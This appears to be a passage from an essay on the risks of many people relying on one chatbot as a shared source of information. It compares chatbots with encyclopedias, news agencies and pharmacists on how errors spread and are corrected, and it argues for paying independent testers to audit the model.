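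A good policy on confidence would protect the group as well as the individual. In the voting example, suppose that half of the voters defer to the model. When the model is wrong, their votes make the majority wrong too. If the model hedged on the questions it gets wrong, and slightly more than two in five of the deferring voters used their own judgment as a result, the share of all voters who still deferred would fall below 29% and the majority would be right. As with individual users, this works only if the hedges separate wrong answers from right ones.

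### Encyclopedias and news agencies

People have long relied on sources that serve many readers, so shared sources of error are not new. A mistake in a popular encyclopedia misinforms everyone who reads the entry, and a mistake in a news agency's report can appear in hundreds of newspapers by the next morning. Two newspapers that print the same agency report are no more independent on that story than two friends who asked the same chatbot. Yet few people think that encyclopedia readers are generally unjustified in believing what they read.

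An encyclopedia gives every reader of an edition the same text, so a chemist who finds a mistake in an entry can cite the page where other readers will find the same mistake. Wikipedia also keeps a public history of changes to each article and a page where readers can dispute them. A chatbot's error, by contrast, may appear for one wording of a question and not for another, so a user who reports it may find that nobody can reproduce it. Correcting it for that wording may leave it in place for others.

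News agencies put their names on their reports, and newspapers usually print the credit, so a careful reader who sees the same agency named in two papers knows to count them as one source. When people pass on something a chatbot told them, they often don't mention the chatbot, and their listeners then count them as separate sources. A news agency can also send a correction to every newspaper that received the report. A chatbot company can change the answer that future users will get, but people who have already acted on the old answer will normally not hear about the change.

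Chatbots have some advantages in this comparison. An encyclopedia can't answer a question about one person's prescription, and a printed one may keep its errors for years. A chatbot that links to the leaflet it used lets the user check the answer outside the shared source, as an agency credit does, but only if the user follows the link and the leaflet's author did not rely on the same model.

### Auditing and correcting a shared source

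Testers can examine a shared source once on everybody's behalf, because the results for one version of a model are relevant to all its users. If the test takes a thousand questions, learning as much about a thousand pharmacists would take a million questions. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when the outcome depends on one algorithm's ranking than when it depends on many.

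A shared model can spread corrections as efficiently as errors. Suppose that 1,000 people a month ask about the same two drugs, and that pharmacists and a chatbot are each wrong about such questions 5% of the time. Over a year, the pharmacists will give about 600 wrong answers, spread among 12,000 people. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer and nobody corrects it, it has a 5% chance of misinforming all 12,000, which also averages 600 wrong answers. If testers find any such error and the developer removes it after a month, the average falls to 50. Pharmacists can also learn from a bulletin, but each of them has to read it.

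The same efficiency makes a bad update dangerous, since it can replace a right answer with a wrong one for everybody at once. The advantage also depends on somebody finding the error. A customer who gets different answers from two pharmacists learns that at least one is wrong, but when every user gets the same wrong answer, no disagreement alerts them. Users also have too little reason to look. By an earlier calculation, catching one of a chatbot's errors takes about 25 minutes of reading leaflets, which is often too long to be worthwhile for one person's benefit. If each error a user caught led to a correction for the thousand people who would ask the same question next month, the 25 minutes would be well worth it, but nearly all of the benefit would go to strangers.

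That is a good reason to pay testers instead of relying on users to check the model's answers. The testers need reference answers from pharmacologists who reached them without consulting the model, because otherwise the test will measure how well the model's answers match each other.
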